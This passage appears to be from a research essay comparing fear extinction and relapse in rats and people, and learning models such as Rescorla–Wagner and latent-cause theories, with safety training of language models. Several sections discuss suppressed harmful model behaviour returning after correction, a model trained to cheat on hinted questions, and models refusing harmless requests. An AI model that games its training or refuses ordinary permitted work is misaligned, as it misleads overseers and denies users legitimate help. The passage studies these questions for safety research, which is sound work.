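If the experiments on rats didn't apply to people, they would be a poor guide to language models. Boschen and colleagues review several attempts to reproduce the laboratory forms of relapse in people with phobias. In one, people with a fear of spiders had a two-hour treatment session and were tested a week later. Those tested in a new place showed a moderate renewal of fear compared with those tested in the treatment room. A similar study with a two-week gap found renewal in heart rate and avoidance but not in what people reported feeling. Another suggested that the effects of caffeine can serve as a context, so a context need not be a place.

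Other studies found no such effect. Boschen and colleagues cite one in which a change of building made no difference after three months. *The association between fear extinction, the ability to accomplish exposure* tested people with specific phobias in a familiar and a new setting some time after therapy. It found no difference between the settings in how close people came to what they feared or how afraid they felt at the final distance. Fear at that distance had risen since the end of treatment, but the participants' questionnaires showed no return of fear. Renewal is therefore much less reliable in patients than in the experiments by Charles and colleagues, where nearly every rat showed it.

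What people believe about the treatment may explain some of this. Dunsmoor and colleagues point out that a learner may conclude from extinction that the cue no longer predicts the outcome, that it predicts the outcome less reliably, or that it predicts the outcome as well as ever but something is temporarily preventing it. All three beliefs reduce fear during the treatment, but the third gives the learner a reason to be afraid again as soon as circumstances change.

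Reinstatement is hard to test in patients, because researchers would have to frighten people who have just recovered. Boschen and colleagues describe one attempt with people who had been afraid of snakes or spiders. Two weeks after successful treatment, half of them received an electric shock during the test. Those who were shocked reported more general anxiety than the others, but no more fear of the animal. The researchers suspected that the shock was too mild, since it did not raise heart rate. In a laboratory experiment with students who had learned to associate a face with shock, extra shocks after extinction brought back the fear of that face. A reinstatement experiment on a language model would also need to check that the harmful material was strong enough to have an effect. If a little harmful material on another subject fails to revive a suppressed behaviour, that is weak evidence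 against reinstatement unless the same material changed the model's behaviour in some other way.

Predicting which patients will relapse is harder still. Fagioli and colleagues note that neither how strong the fear is before treatment nor how much it falls has reliably predicted its return. They analysed data from 40 people with an intense fear of public speaking, who gave four five-minute speeches to a camera in a single session. A month later, they spoke once to a camera and once to a live audience. On average, their anxiety before speaking to the live audience was higher than it had been at the end of treatment, but their anxiety before speaking to the camera was not. This looks like renewal, though a live audience may simply be more frightening than a camera.

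The same 40 people had also taken a reaction-time test of their automatic attitude to public speaking. They sorted pictures using two keys, and the researchers compared their speed when pictures of public speaking shared a key with "I like" and when they shared one with "I don't like". An earlier analysis of these data found that people whose automatic attitude had become less negative during treatment were less likely to relapse, whereas people's own reports of their fear did not predict relapse. The proposed explanation is that some patients come to see public speaking as harmless, while others only learn to control their fear, which takes effort and can fail under strain. The evidence comes from one small sample and a test of modest reliability. If the explanation is correct, two patients can finish therapy with equal scores but very different risks of relapse, and two language models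 with equal refusal rates could likewise differ in how likely their suppressed behaviours are to return.

Few studies have compared people's extinction learning in the laboratory with how well they later do in therapy. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* lists a study of 43 people with spider phobia in which conditioning measured before treatment correlated with the long-term outcome. Most of the clinical studies the review lists tested people only 24 hours after extinction, but the relapses that matter to patients happen over months or years.

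Duits (2015) combined 44 conditioning studies, with 963 anxiety patients and 1,222 comparison participants, and found that patients responded more strongly to the danger cue during extinction. This difference does not show that slow extinction causes relapse. As its title indicates, *High Current Anxiety Symptoms, But Not a Past Anxiety Disorder Diagnosis* links impaired extinction to how anxious people are now and not to whether they once had a disorder, so the impairment may come and go with the anxiety. Laboratory extinction is a plausible account of how exposure therapy works and why it sometimes fails, but there is little evidence that it can identify which patients will relapse.

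### Why fear spreads

Patients often fear many more things than the one that originally frightened them. Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) explain that fear spreads this way because treating something dangerous as safe (a miss) usually does more harm than treating something safe as dangerous (a false alarm).

A short calculation shows how this widens fear. Let *p* be the probability that a new stimulus is dangerous, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring the stimulus costs *pM* on average, and reacting to it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Reacting is therefore the better choice when

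*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, it makes sense to react to anything with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, even though nine out of ten reactions at that threshold will be unnecessary. A developer who penalises harmful answers much more heavily than needless refusals gives a language model the same trade-off.

Fear can therefore spread widely because the learner is bad at telling the stimuli apart, or because the learner can tell them apart but still prefers to be careful. Kaczkurkin and Lissek (2013), in *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits*, offer some evidence for a third possibility, that the learner misjudges *p*. They expected people with strong obsessive-compulsive traits to generalise fear more than others. The evidence pointed to one component of those traits, a tendency to overestimate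 threat.

### Measuring the spread

In the standard laboratory experiment, the researcher repeatedly shows a participant two simple shapes, for example a large circle and a small one. A mild shock often follows the large circle but never the small one. This continues until the participant expects a shock only after the large circle. The researcher then adds circles of intermediate sizes, which never come with a shock.

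At each circle, participants may rate how likely a shock is. Researchers can also measure sweating through skin conductance, or play a sudden noise and measure the startle response, which fear strengthens. They plot the average response to each circle in order of size to get the generalisation gradient. It typically peaks at the stimulus that preceded the shock, as *Generalization of fear-potentiated startle in the presence of auditory cues* describes.

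Two groups can differ in the height of this curve or in its slope. Suppose a comparison group gives average ratings of 9, 5, 2 and 1 to four circles, from the dangerous one to the safe one. If patients gave 10, 6, 3 and 2, they would be more fearful of every circle, but this would not be overgeneralisation, because their fear would fall off just as quickly. If they gave 9, 8, 6 and 2, their fear would have spread further, which is overgeneralisation.

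Shmuel Lissek and colleagues carried out the best-known studies of patients. According to *Reduced autobiographical memory specificity is associated with impaired discrimination learning*, they found that people with panic disorder generalised fear more than healthy participants did. In another of their experiments, people with panic disorder expected the shock more, and startled more, even at the cue that had always been safe. Researchers have also linked overgeneralisation to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people worry excessively about many things.

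Later experiments extended the method to other stimuli and disorders, and their results were less uniform. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Overgeneralization of conditioned fear in patients with social anxiety disorder*, compared 26 patients with 25 healthy people. They used two neutral faces as cues, an angry face with contemptuous remarks as the outcome, and eight blends of the neutral faces to measure how far the fear spread. The patients overgeneralised their fear. Neueder, Andreatta and Pauli (2019), in *Contextual Fear Conditioning and Fear Generalization in Individuals With Panic Attacks*, used places in virtual reality instead of shapes. The 21 people who had panic attacks reported more spread of anxiety than the 22 who did not, but their startle and skin conductance showed no such difference.

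Groups of this size are too small to settle the question, because with 20 people in each group, a true difference of half a standard deviation reaches statistical significance in only about a third of experiments. Meta-analyses are more informative because they pool the results of many experiments. There are two on this question, *A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* and *Fear one, fear them all* (Fraunfelter, Gerdes and Alpers, 2022). *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, the plan for a long-term study of adolescents and adults, reports that both show a "modest but consistent" increase in fear generalization in people with anxiety disorders.

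The larger analysis of conditioning by Duits found that patients feared the safe cue more than other people did, and this difference was robust. It could mean that fear of the dangerous cue had spread to the safe one, or that patients have trouble suppressing fear even when they know they are safe. An experiment with only two cues cannot separate these explanations, which is one reason for using a series of shapes.

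Healthy people generalise fear too. People with anxiety disorders do so only modestly more, and through the same kind of learning. If refusal in language models works similarly, ordinary learning would cause some refusals of harmless requests, and a model that shows them need not have anything unusual wrong with its training.

### Spread by meaning

Circles differ only in appearance, but people also generalise from what things mean. To study this, Joseph Dunsmoor and colleagues developed a method in which the cue is a whole category, such as animals or tools. Laing and Dunsmoor, in *Pattern separation of fear extinction memory*, used it with 41 volunteers, most of them women of about 18 or 19. In the conditioning phase, each person saw 24 pictures of animals and 24 of tools. Some people received a shock after half of the animal pictures and none of the tool pictures, and for others the categories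 were swapped.

No picture appeared twice, so the participants could not learn to fear any particular one. Instead, they learned something about animals or tools in general. They expected shocks mainly after pictures from the dangerous category, and by the second half of the phase they also sweated more when they saw those pictures.

Members of a category often look alike, so this design does not fully separate meaning from appearance. Boldrin, Quigley and Dymond (2025), in *Symbolic or derived generalization of fear and avoidance in humans*, review experiments that separate them better, in which fear spreads between stimuli that do not physically resemble each other. For example, if a person learns that a nonsense word and an abstract shape stand for the same thing, and the word later predicts a shock, the person may also fear the shape, although no shock has ever followed it.

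Human fear spreads along both kinds of similarity, so the sixth prediction, that refusal follows similarity, would fit refusals that track either shared words or a shared subject. Supporters who choose their measure of similarity beforehand therefore also have to say how the two kinds should combine.

### Extinction spreads less than fear

Laing and Dunsmoor designed their experiment to compare memories formed during fear conditioning and extinction. After the conditioning phase, the volunteers saw 48 new pictures from the same two categories without any shocks, and their expectation of shock declined. The next day they took a surprise memory test that mixed pictures they had seen with close lookalikes and entirely new pictures. They labelled each one "old", "similar" or "new".

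The researchers measured generalisation in memory as

*P*(old | lookalike) − *P*(old | new picture)

The first term is how often people mistook a lookalike for a picture they had seen. The second corrects for a general tendency to answer "old". On this measure, pictures from the dangerous category scored 0.10 higher when they came from the conditioning phase than from the extinction phase. A separate score for telling lookalikes apart from the originals was 0.14 higher for the extinction pictures. People thus remembered the extinction pictures more precisely than the conditioning pictures. Laing and Dunsmoor suggest that overly precise memories of extinction may contribute to relapse, because a new example will remind a person of the danger more readily than of the safety.

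However, the experiment did not measure relapse, and one of its results complicates this suggestion. The volunteers were also asked which phase each picture had appeared in, and they tended to assign pictures from the dangerous category to the phase with the shocks. Those with more precise memories of extinction made this mistake less (the correlation was −0.43). Precision may therefore limit how far safety spreads while helping people remember which experiences were safe. Memories were also precise for pictures from the category never paired with a shock, so precision may be a feature of safe experiences in general rather than of extinction in particular.

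*Spreading the reduction of fear*, a review of conditioning experiments in people, reports that extinguishing fear of the original cue effectively reduces fear of similar stimuli. Extinguishing fear of one or more similar stimuli does much less to reduce fear of the original cue or of other similar stimuli. This is a problem for exposure therapy, which can rarely reproduce the original experience. A therapist treating a fear of dogs, for example, works with whatever dog is available rather than the one that bit the patient.

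The fifth prediction, that suppression generalises less widely than the behaviour, needs revising. The human evidence suggests that suppression will spread well if corrective training uses the material that produced the behaviour, and poorly if it uses only similar material. In the cheating experiment, He and colleagues corrected their model with the same kind of hinted question that had taught it to cheat, so the comparison predicts a fairly broad effect. By contrast, developers do not know exactly which pretraining texts produced a model's harmful behaviour, and they train the model to refuse requests that they or their testers have written. In the review's terms, they are extinguishing similar stimuli but not the original.

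Researchers could test this with a model organism. They would train a model to behave harmfully on one set of prompts, then correct one copy on the same prompts and another copy on similar ones. Both copies would then be tested on the original prompts and on a third set. If the comparison holds, the first copy should do better on both. Most people in machine learning would expect that result on the original prompts anyway, so the third set is the more informative test.

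### Training people to tell the difference

If fear spreads partly because people do not distinguish dangerous things from similar harmless ones, practice in telling them apart should help. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* reports a conditioning experiment in which people who had such practice avoided harmless stimuli less. This result concerns avoidance in a laboratory task, and trials with patients would be needed to show that the training narrows long-standing fears.

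Some evidence suggests that patients could benefit. *Reduced autobiographical memory specificity is associated with impaired discrimination learning* tested patients on a learning task with nothing unpleasant in it, to find out whether their difficulty was confined to fear. Patients whose memories of their own lives were less specific were also worse at learning to discriminate. This association does not show which problem causes the other, but it suggests that some overgeneralisation comes from a broader difficulty with telling things apart.

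*Alignment Fine-Tuning* recommends the same kind of practice for language models, training them on dangerous cases and their harmless neighbours together. The calculation about misses and false alarms shows why this could work better than penalising refusals more. A heavier penalty raises *F*, and with it the level of danger at which refusing becomes worthwhile. The model will then refuse fewer harmless requests, but it will also answer more harmful ones. Better discrimination improves the estimate of *p* for each request, so it can reduce both kinds of mistake.

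## Learning models of extinction and their tests in transformers

Behaviour alone rarely shows how much of a memory survives extinction. Psychologists therefore also describe learning with equations, which must specify what the learner stores and what each trial changes. Different equations predict different amounts of erasure, and researchers can run some of them inside artificial neural networks.

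### One cue

Many of these models descend from a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, use a modern version. The learner first predicts the outcome by adding up the weights of the cues that are present:

*ŷ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

It then sees whether the outcome occurs and adjusts each weight:

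*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + *λx*ᵢ(*y* − *ŷ*)

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if cue *i* is present and 0 if not, and the weight *w*ᵢ is how strongly that cue predicts the outcome. A new cue starts with a weight of 0. The outcome *y* is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if not, and *λ* is the learning rate, a small positive number. The prediction error is *y* − *ŷ*. The larger the prediction *ŷ*, the more the rat freezes.

Suppose a tone is the only cue and *λ* is 0.2. The first shock raises the tone's weight from 0 to 0.2, the second raises it to 0.36, and further shocks bring it close to 1. During extinction *y* is 0, so each trial removes a fifth of the remaining weight. The weight falls from about 1 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on towards 0, its value before training. The weight is the rule's only record of past trials, so the rule predicts that after thorough extinction there is no relapse of any kind and relearning is exactly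 as slow as the first learning.

In *The computational nature of memory modification*, Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) call this prediction the rule's main weakness. Paskewitz and colleagues reply that the prediction follows only if the rat ignores its surroundings. Rescorla and Wagner's original paper already treated the surroundings as a cue.

### Context as a second cue

Now suppose the rat learned to fear the tone in one chamber and extinction takes place in another. The tone's prediction starts at 1 and the new chamber's at 0, with a learning rate of 0.2 for both. The tone and the new chamber are both present throughout extinction, so each trial lowers both predictions by a fifth of their sum.

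| Extinction trials so far | Tone | Chamber | Sum (predicted shock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 0.22 |
| Many | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the sum reaches 0, no error is left, and learning stops with half of the tone's weight intact. The chamber has become a conditioned inhibitor, a safety signal that cancels the remaining fear. If the rat hears the tone somewhere else, the prediction is 0.5 and half of the response returns. Researchers have long disputed whether extinction erases fear or inhibits it, and in this model it erases part of the fear and inhibits the rest.

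The split is even only because the two learning rates are equal. If the tone learns at rate *a* and the chamber at rate *b*, the tone keeps a share *b* / (*a* + *b*) of its weight. If the rat hardly notices the chamber, so that *b* is 0.05 while *a* is 0.2, the tone keeps only a fifth of its weight.

The same arithmetic can produce the usual ranking of the three forms of renewal. Suppose that the first chamber (A) also picked up a little fear, so that the tone is at 0.8 and A at 0.2. Extinction in chamber B takes the tone to 0.4 and B to −0.4. The prediction is then 0.6 if the rat returns to A (ABA renewal) and 0.4 if it moves to a third chamber (ABC renewal). If extinction takes place in A instead, the tone ends at 0.3 and A at −0.3, so the prediction in B is only 0.3 (AAB renewal). AAB renewal is also the weakest in Paskewitz and colleagues' simulations, though by a small margin. These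 simulations include the intervals between trials, when the rat sits in chamber A without a shock and A loses some of the weight it gained. The less fear A retains, the closer ABA renewal comes to ABC renewal, which may be why Charles and colleagues found the two about equal.

Under the original rule, these intervals would again lead to erasure. An inhibitory chamber on its own produces a negative prediction, so when no shock comes, the error is positive and the chamber's weight rises towards 0. The next tone then loses more of its own weight, and in the long run both weights reach 0. Paskewitz and colleagues prevent this by replacing any negative prediction with 0, since an animal cannot receive less than no shock. A 1974 experiment by Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla supports the change. They repeatedly presented an inhibitory cue by itself, and afterwards it inhibited fear as well as an inhibitory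 cue they had not presented this way.

Reinstatement also works through the chamber, because a shock without the tone raises the weight of the chamber where it happens. In the example, two such shocks raise the extinction chamber's weight from −0.5 to −0.1, and the tone then predicts 0.4 there. A light that has never come before a shock still predicts nothing, as in Rescorla and Cunningham's experiment. More shocks would raise the chamber's weight above 0 and make the rat fear neutral things there too.

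The context also affects relearning. If the shocks resume in the extinction chamber, the tone and chamber together start from 0, as they did when the rat first learned, so relearning is no faster than the original learning. In a neutral chamber, the tone starts from 0.5 and has only half the distance to cover. This agrees with Bouton's finding that relearning is slow in the extinction context, and it shows that a single rule can produce both fast and slow relearning while still predicting which will occur.

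To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues also assume that negative weights fade with time while positive ones do not. In their simulation, a negative weight shrinks by 0.2% at each time step. After 250 steps, the chamber's weight in the example would have gone from −0.5 to about −0.3, and the tone would predict 0.2. In an experiment they cite (Hendersen, 1978), an inhibitory cue reduced fear less after 35 days than after one day, although the fear itself had not changed. Their assumption also predicts that spontaneous recovery will be stronger in the extinction chamber than elsewhere, because the rat has inhibition to lose only in that chamber. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this.

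However, fading inhibition cannot restore more fear than the tone has kept. In Quirk's rats, fear of the tone recovered completely within ten days. The model can explain this only if extinction barely weakened the tone's prediction of shock, or if a much weaker prediction is enough to produce maximal freezing. When two tones are extinguished at different times in the same chamber and then tested together, the tone extinguished earlier recovers more. The model wrongly predicts equal recovery, because both tones share the chamber's inhibition.

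Another problem is that the simplest version predicts that a chamber that signals safety will reduce fear of everything in it, but Charles and colleagues found that it did not reduce fear of a click. Paskewitz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues (2000), in which rats had extinction with two cues, each in its own chamber. The rats showed more fear when each cue appeared in the other's chamber, although both chambers had been equally safe. Paskewitz and colleagues handle this by adding a third feature, present only when a particular cue and chamber occur together. If all three features learn at the same rate, each accounts for a third of the loss, so the chamber still reduces fear of a click by 0.33. To match Charles and colleagues' result, nearly all the inhibition would have to go to the combination.

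The added feature also predicts that extinction is faster after a change of chamber, but the evidence for this is mixed. Paskewitz and colleagues chose their parameters by hand and aimed only to reproduce which group of animals shows more fear. Their simulations show that the rule can produce relapse, which many psychologists had denied, but not that animals learn this way.

Rajagopal and Polk (2024), in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, propose that extinction erases nothing. Their model has separate pathways for the cue and the context. A shock strengthens both, but it strengthens the cue pathway faster. Presenting the cue without a shock leaves the cue's connections unchanged and strengthens only a link between the context and a group of cells that opposes the fear. Context links fade with time and cue links do not, so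 fear returns after a delay. It also returns in a new place, because the opposing link depends on the context. Counterconditioning pairs the cue with a reward, which strengthens a link from the cue itself to the opposing cells. That link does not fade and works in any context, so the model predicts less relapse than after extinction. Rajagopal and Polk leave this prediction for experiments to test. The prediction matters for safety training, which is closer to counterconditioning than to extinction.

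The Rescorla–Wagner rule also resembles fine-tuning. As Qiao recounts, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out in 1981 that it is the same as the delta rule, a 1960 method for training a simple artificial neuron. Fine-tuning likewise changes weights in response to an error and spreads the change over whatever features are active. If every refusal example arrives in the same chat format, training may attach part of the correction to the format and leave part of the harmful tendency in place. The rule matches training exactly only for a single linear layer with a squared error, and a large language model has many nonlinear layers. The resemblance is therefore a reason to look for suppression that depends on context, but only experiments can show whether it occurs.

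### Inferring a new situation

A latent cause is a hidden situation that the learner believes is producing its current experience. In Gershman and colleagues' model, the tone has a separate weight for each latent cause, and the learner makes its prediction by averaging these weights in proportion to each cause's current probability. The learner prefers to explain its experience with few causes and expects a recent cause to continue. If none of the existing causes predicts events well, it infers a new one.

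A prediction error can therefore either change the weights of the old cause or lead the learner to infer a new one. The old memory changes most when the error is of intermediate size. It changes only slightly after a small error, because there is little to correct, and after a very large one, because the learner assigns the trial to a new cause and updates that cause instead.

The parameters that Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, use for rats provide an example. The rats heard three tones with shocks, and a day later 24 tones. In the standard condition, none of the later tones came with a shock. A new cause starts with a shock probability of 0.05, and each shock closes 40% of the gap to 1. After three shocks the first cause therefore predicts another with a probability of 0.79. Its probability of producing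 a tone has meanwhile risen from 0.5 to 0.74. Suppose that overnight the first cause has dropped to its minimum prior weight of 0.1, while a new cause has a weight of 0.2. The next tone comes without a shock, and the learner compares

first cause: 0.1 × 0.74 × 0.21 ≈ 0.015

new cause: 0.2 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.095

In each line, the second number is the probability of a tone and the third is the probability of no shock. The probability of the new cause is 0.095 / 0.110, or about 86%. If the learner settles on the new cause, it learns about that cause from the 23 tones that follow, and the first cause still predicts shock with a probability of 0.79. If the tone had come with a shock, the probability of the first cause would have been about 92%.

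At the end of extinction, with one unit of time per trial, the learner estimates the probability of a shock at below 1%. A month later, both causes have dropped to the minimum weight, and the same calculation gives about 23%. The estimate rises because the learner is less sure which situation it is in, even though its memories have not changed.

Gershman and colleagues' model weights each past trial in inverse proportion to the time since it occurred. If extinction came a day after conditioning, an extinction trial counts twice as much as a conditioning trial on the following day, but only 3% more after a month. Because an extinction trial always counts for more, Gershman and colleagues conclude that spontaneous recovery should never be complete. They acknowledge that a few experiments seem to contradict this, and Quirk's result does too. Complete recovery is therefore hard to explain with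 either family of models.

Some of the best evidence for latent causes comes from experiments that vary how surprising extinction is. Song and colleagues modelled one in which two groups of rats each received five shocks during the 24 extinction trials. The intervals between shocks grew steadily longer for one group and mostly shrank for the other. Less fear returned in the first group, as expected if a gradual change led the rats to update the old memory.

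In a later series of six rat experiments, researchers instead weakened the shocks over three days before stopping them. In the pooled data, 46 rats given this gradual treatment showed less spontaneous recovery than 47 given ordinary extinction. The same weak shocks in a scrambled order did not reduce recovery, and neither did an immediate drop to the weakest shock. When extinction took place in a different chamber, or three weeks after conditioning, the gradual treatment led to more recovery than ordinary extinction. This fits the general idea, since a new place is surprising and could prompt the rat to start a new memory. However, the particular model being tested had predicted that a change of chamber would make no difference. Most groups had only eight rats, and several individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

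Some of the success of latent-cause models comes from adjustments made after the results were known. The original version could not explain why the order of the five shocks mattered, so Song and colleagues added assumptions until it could. They assumed, for example, that rats commit to the most probable explanation between sessions and tend to repeat what they did on the last trial. They also fitted the model's nine parameters to the data. Even so, the model produced no overall rise in fear in the group with shortening intervals, although the rats in that group showed one.

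Berwian, Pisupati and colleagues, in *Selective maintenance of negative memories as a mechanism of spontaneous recovery*, fitted models of this kind to data from 213 people in an online experiment. A picture of a moon came before a scream half the time, and a picture of a candle never did. The participants then saw 18 moons without a scream and spent about 15 minutes on another task. When the moon returned, 127 of them expected a scream more than they had at the end of extinction, and their expectation for the candle did not rise similarly. Berwian and colleagues favour a model in which memories fade more slowly for causes that produce screams, which was the only model that reproduced the amount of recovery. For 151 people, however, a simpler model in which memories of all causes fade equally did better. Berwian and colleagues also note that their data cannot distinguish their explanation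 from Paskewitz and colleagues' proposal that inhibition fades.

The two families make different predictions that researchers could test in a language model. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a larger error always changes the old weights more, whereas under a latent-cause model it can leave the old memory better protected. Ordinary fine-tuning has no separate step for deciding whether to form a new memory, which favours the Rescorla–Wagner prediction, though a large network might learn to separate situations on its own. A researcher could correct two copies of a model organism with the same examples, phasing out the harmful ones gradually for one copy and grouping them all at the start for the other. If the two copies behaved equally well afterwards but the abruptly corrected one later relapsed more, that would be evidence for latent causes.

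### Conditioning within a prompt

Qiao compares attention to conditioning. For each token, an attention layer computes a key (a label), a value (the content stored under that label) and a query (used to search the labels of earlier tokens). Qiao treats the key as the cue, the value as the outcome and the query as the cue at test.

In standard attention, known as softmax attention, all earlier keys and values remain available. The layer returns an average of the values in which those with the best-matching keys count most. Linear attention is a cheaper alternative that compresses everything into one matrix, *S*. The simplest version adds every new association to the matrix regardless of what is already there. A version called DeltaNet first checks what the matrix predicts and stores only the error:

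*S* ← *S* + *βk*ᵀ(*v* − *kS*)

Here *k* is the key, *v* the value and *β* the learning rate, and *k*ᵀ is the key written as a column. This rule matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule term for term, with *S* in place of the weights, *k* in place of the cues and *v* in place of the outcome. The match has some practical relevance because large models such as Qwen3-Next combine softmax attention with a variant of DeltaNet.

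A trained network may not behave like the equation inside it, so Qiao trained small networks of one or two layers to recall random pairs from earlier in a sequence, then tested them on conditioning experiments that were not in their training. In a test called blocking, the network first learns that cue A predicts an outcome and then sees A and B together with the same outcome. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the network should learn little about B, because A already predicts the outcome and leaves almost no error. With a learning rate of 0.3 and eight trials of A alone, the equation gives a blocking score of 1 − 0.7⁸, or 0.94. Trained one-layer DeltaNet networks scored 0.26 on a different scale, against 0.02 for simple addition and 0.01 for softmax, so the theory predicts which networks show blocking but not how much.

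Extinction matched the theory less closely. In theory, DeltaNet loses 97% of the response after ten trials without the outcome. The trained one-layer DeltaNet networks lost 13.9% after eight, and they lost 9.3% even when Qiao replaced the extinction trials with unrelated pairs. Networks with softmax attention lost 94.2%. The DeltaNet networks showed no relapse, but this is weaker evidence of erasure than it first appears, because a response that has barely declined has little room to return.

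Qiao also paired a cue with one outcome and then with a different one, which is closer to counterconditioning than to extinction. DeltaNet behaved as the equation predicts, keeping only 6.5% of the first association. Softmax attention kept 67.6%, although it had extinguished the association almost completely when the cue was followed by no outcome.

For renewal, Qiao marked the contexts with extra tokens. The network learned about cue A in context X₁, had extinction in X₂ and was tested in X₁ again. The score was

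[(A in X₁) − (N in X₁)] − [(A in X₂) − (N in X₂)]

where N is a cue that the network had never seen. The 38.8% and 43.8% already mentioned are the scores of softmax networks with one layer and two. Of 21 networks with error-correcting rules, 18 showed no renewal on this measure.

The score does not measure the kind of renewal that the Rescorla–Wagner rule explains best. In the earlier example, the cue ends at 0.5, the extinction context at −0.5 and the learning context at 0, so half of the response returns in the learning context. But the score subtracts the effect of each context on the new cue, which gives (0.5 − 0) − (0 − (−0.5)) = 0. Any rule that adds cue and context scores 0, however much the response returns. Qiao's result concerns renewal that is specific to the cue, as in Charles and colleagues' comparison of the tone with the click, so it does not count against Paskewitz and colleagues'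 account of ordinary renewal.

The three exceptions were among the networks with the strongest extinction. Their scores were 85.8%, 62.4% and 15%, and two of them showed more renewal than the softmax networks. The other 18 may have shown no renewal because little had been suppressed. Comparing softmax and DeltaNet networks with the same amount of extinction would show whether this is the reason.

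Softmax attention can produce renewal without inhibition or a second memory. Suppose a prompt presents cue A equally often in context X₁ with the outcome and in context X₂ without it. Suppose also that an idealised attention layer gives an earlier pair seven times as much weight if it matches both the cue and the context of the query as it does if it matches the cue alone. The response to A is then 7/8 in X₁, 1/8 in X₂ and 1/2 in a third context, where both kinds of pair match equally well. If learning and extinction both take place in X₁, a change of context makes no difference. Renewal is therefore strongest in ABA, then ABC, then AAB, which is the ranking Khoo and colleagues found in rats, although Qiao tested only ABA. The trained networks must do more than average, because averaging would remove only half of the response when extinction takes place in the original context.

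Qiao tested for spontaneous recovery by inserting unrelated pairs between extinction and test as a stand-in for elapsed time. In two-layer DeltaNet networks the response seemed to recover by 8.11%, but two other factors could have produced this result. Some tests fell at sequence positions that the networks had never met in training, where their position signals were random. The networks also favoured whatever outcome had appeared in the sequence, even for a cue they had never seen, and this bias faded over time. When Qiao restricted the tests to familiar positions and compared the results with those for an unseen cue, the largest average rise across 60 networks was 0.29%. However, in a later check with blank tokens after strong extinction, the response in six one-layer DeltaNet networks rose 12.4% above the control.

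If a much longer prompt seems to bring back harmful answers in a language model, the researcher needs to compare them with another unwanted behaviour that the model never learned, the same control used in a test of resurgence.

Qiao also measured savings, the psychologists' term for faster relearning of something the learner seems to have lost. In the DeltaNet equation, one new pairing after extinction restored 1.06 times as much as the same pairing gave a fresh cue, so there were almost no savings. The rule predicts this erasure for a single cue without a context.

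All of this happens within one prompt, while the weights stay fixed, and Qiao had not tested any of the predictions in a full-sized model. Renewal in softmax attention is the clearest positive result, but it is also the hardest to carry over to safety training, because it occurs when the original pairs are still in the prompt, and fine-tuning leaves no such record. The experiment is a better model of a conversation in which a user gives an instruction, withdraws it and later returns to the original topic.

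### Savings and recovery in the weights

Evidence about fine-tuning has to come from networks whose weights change. One example is the network in *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases*, which relearned an association faster after extinction. It also learns from errors, with each simulated neuron adjusting its connections by the difference between its actual activity and the activity predicted from the cue. A surprise signal sets the speed of learning, and separate mechanisms handle unexpected outcomes and missing ones. Associations share neurons, so learning one partly disturbs the others. An error-correcting rule can therefore produce savings in a more complicated network, even though Qiao found none in the equation alone.

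*Lost but not erased* (2026) tests a closer counterpart of forgetting in people, using speech models whose training resembles the experience of an adopted child who moves from one language to another. The researchers trained the finished models on the first language again and counted the steps to a fixed level of accuracy. To find which layers gave the adoptee model its advantage in relearning, they swapped layers between it and a matching model. They then briefly trained the joins on the second language, so that a poor fit between the layers would not slow relearning. Swapping layers goes beyond the usual measurement of savings because it can help locate the surviving trace inside the network.

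Savings also build up with practice. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) describes networks that learned a series of visual tasks and retrained on the old ones each time a new one arrived. At first, a new task badly disrupted the earlier ones, but the disruption shrank with each retraining, and by the last few rounds the networks hardly forgot the first task. The effort needed to retrain a task fell roughly as a power of the number of times the network had practised it. The first two tasks did not follow the later pattern, so conclusions drawn from a single cycle of harmful and corrective training, as in most experiments on relapse, may not hold over repeated cycles.

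A large enough network can even recover forgotten material before it is trained on that material again. In *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on 100 documents in the same order five times. The model's error on each document rose while training continued on the others, as expected from forgetting, but began to fall as the document's next turn approached. The researchers call this anticipatory recovery and found it only in models with sufficient capacity.

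They measured the recovery as the share of the forgetting that the model undid before it saw the document again. If the error rose from 2.0 to 3.0 and then fell to 2.6, the score would be 0.4. Such a score can mislead when the model has forgotten little, because even a trivial drop in error is then a large share.

Anticipatory recovery is the closest result in these experiments to spontaneous recovery in a network's weights, but elapsed time does not cause it. It depends on the model having already trained on the documents in a fixed order, so the neighbouring documents probably act as reminders. Safety training does not normally cycle through harmful and corrective material in a fixed order, but the result still matters for the comparison because it shows that training on one text can restore performance on another that the model appeared to have forgotten. A suppressed behaviour might come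 back the same way if later training included material that had once accompanied it.

Savings do not prove that a network holds two competing memories. In the worked example, a tone that has lost half its weight is relearned faster in a neutral chamber simply because its weight starts closer to its old value. A network whose weights have moved only part of the way back from a harmful solution would also relearn quickly. Savings can rule out complete erasure, but only if the comparison is fair. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) points out that researchers have used different baselines: the learner's own earlier progress, its learning of other associations, or a model that never had the first training.

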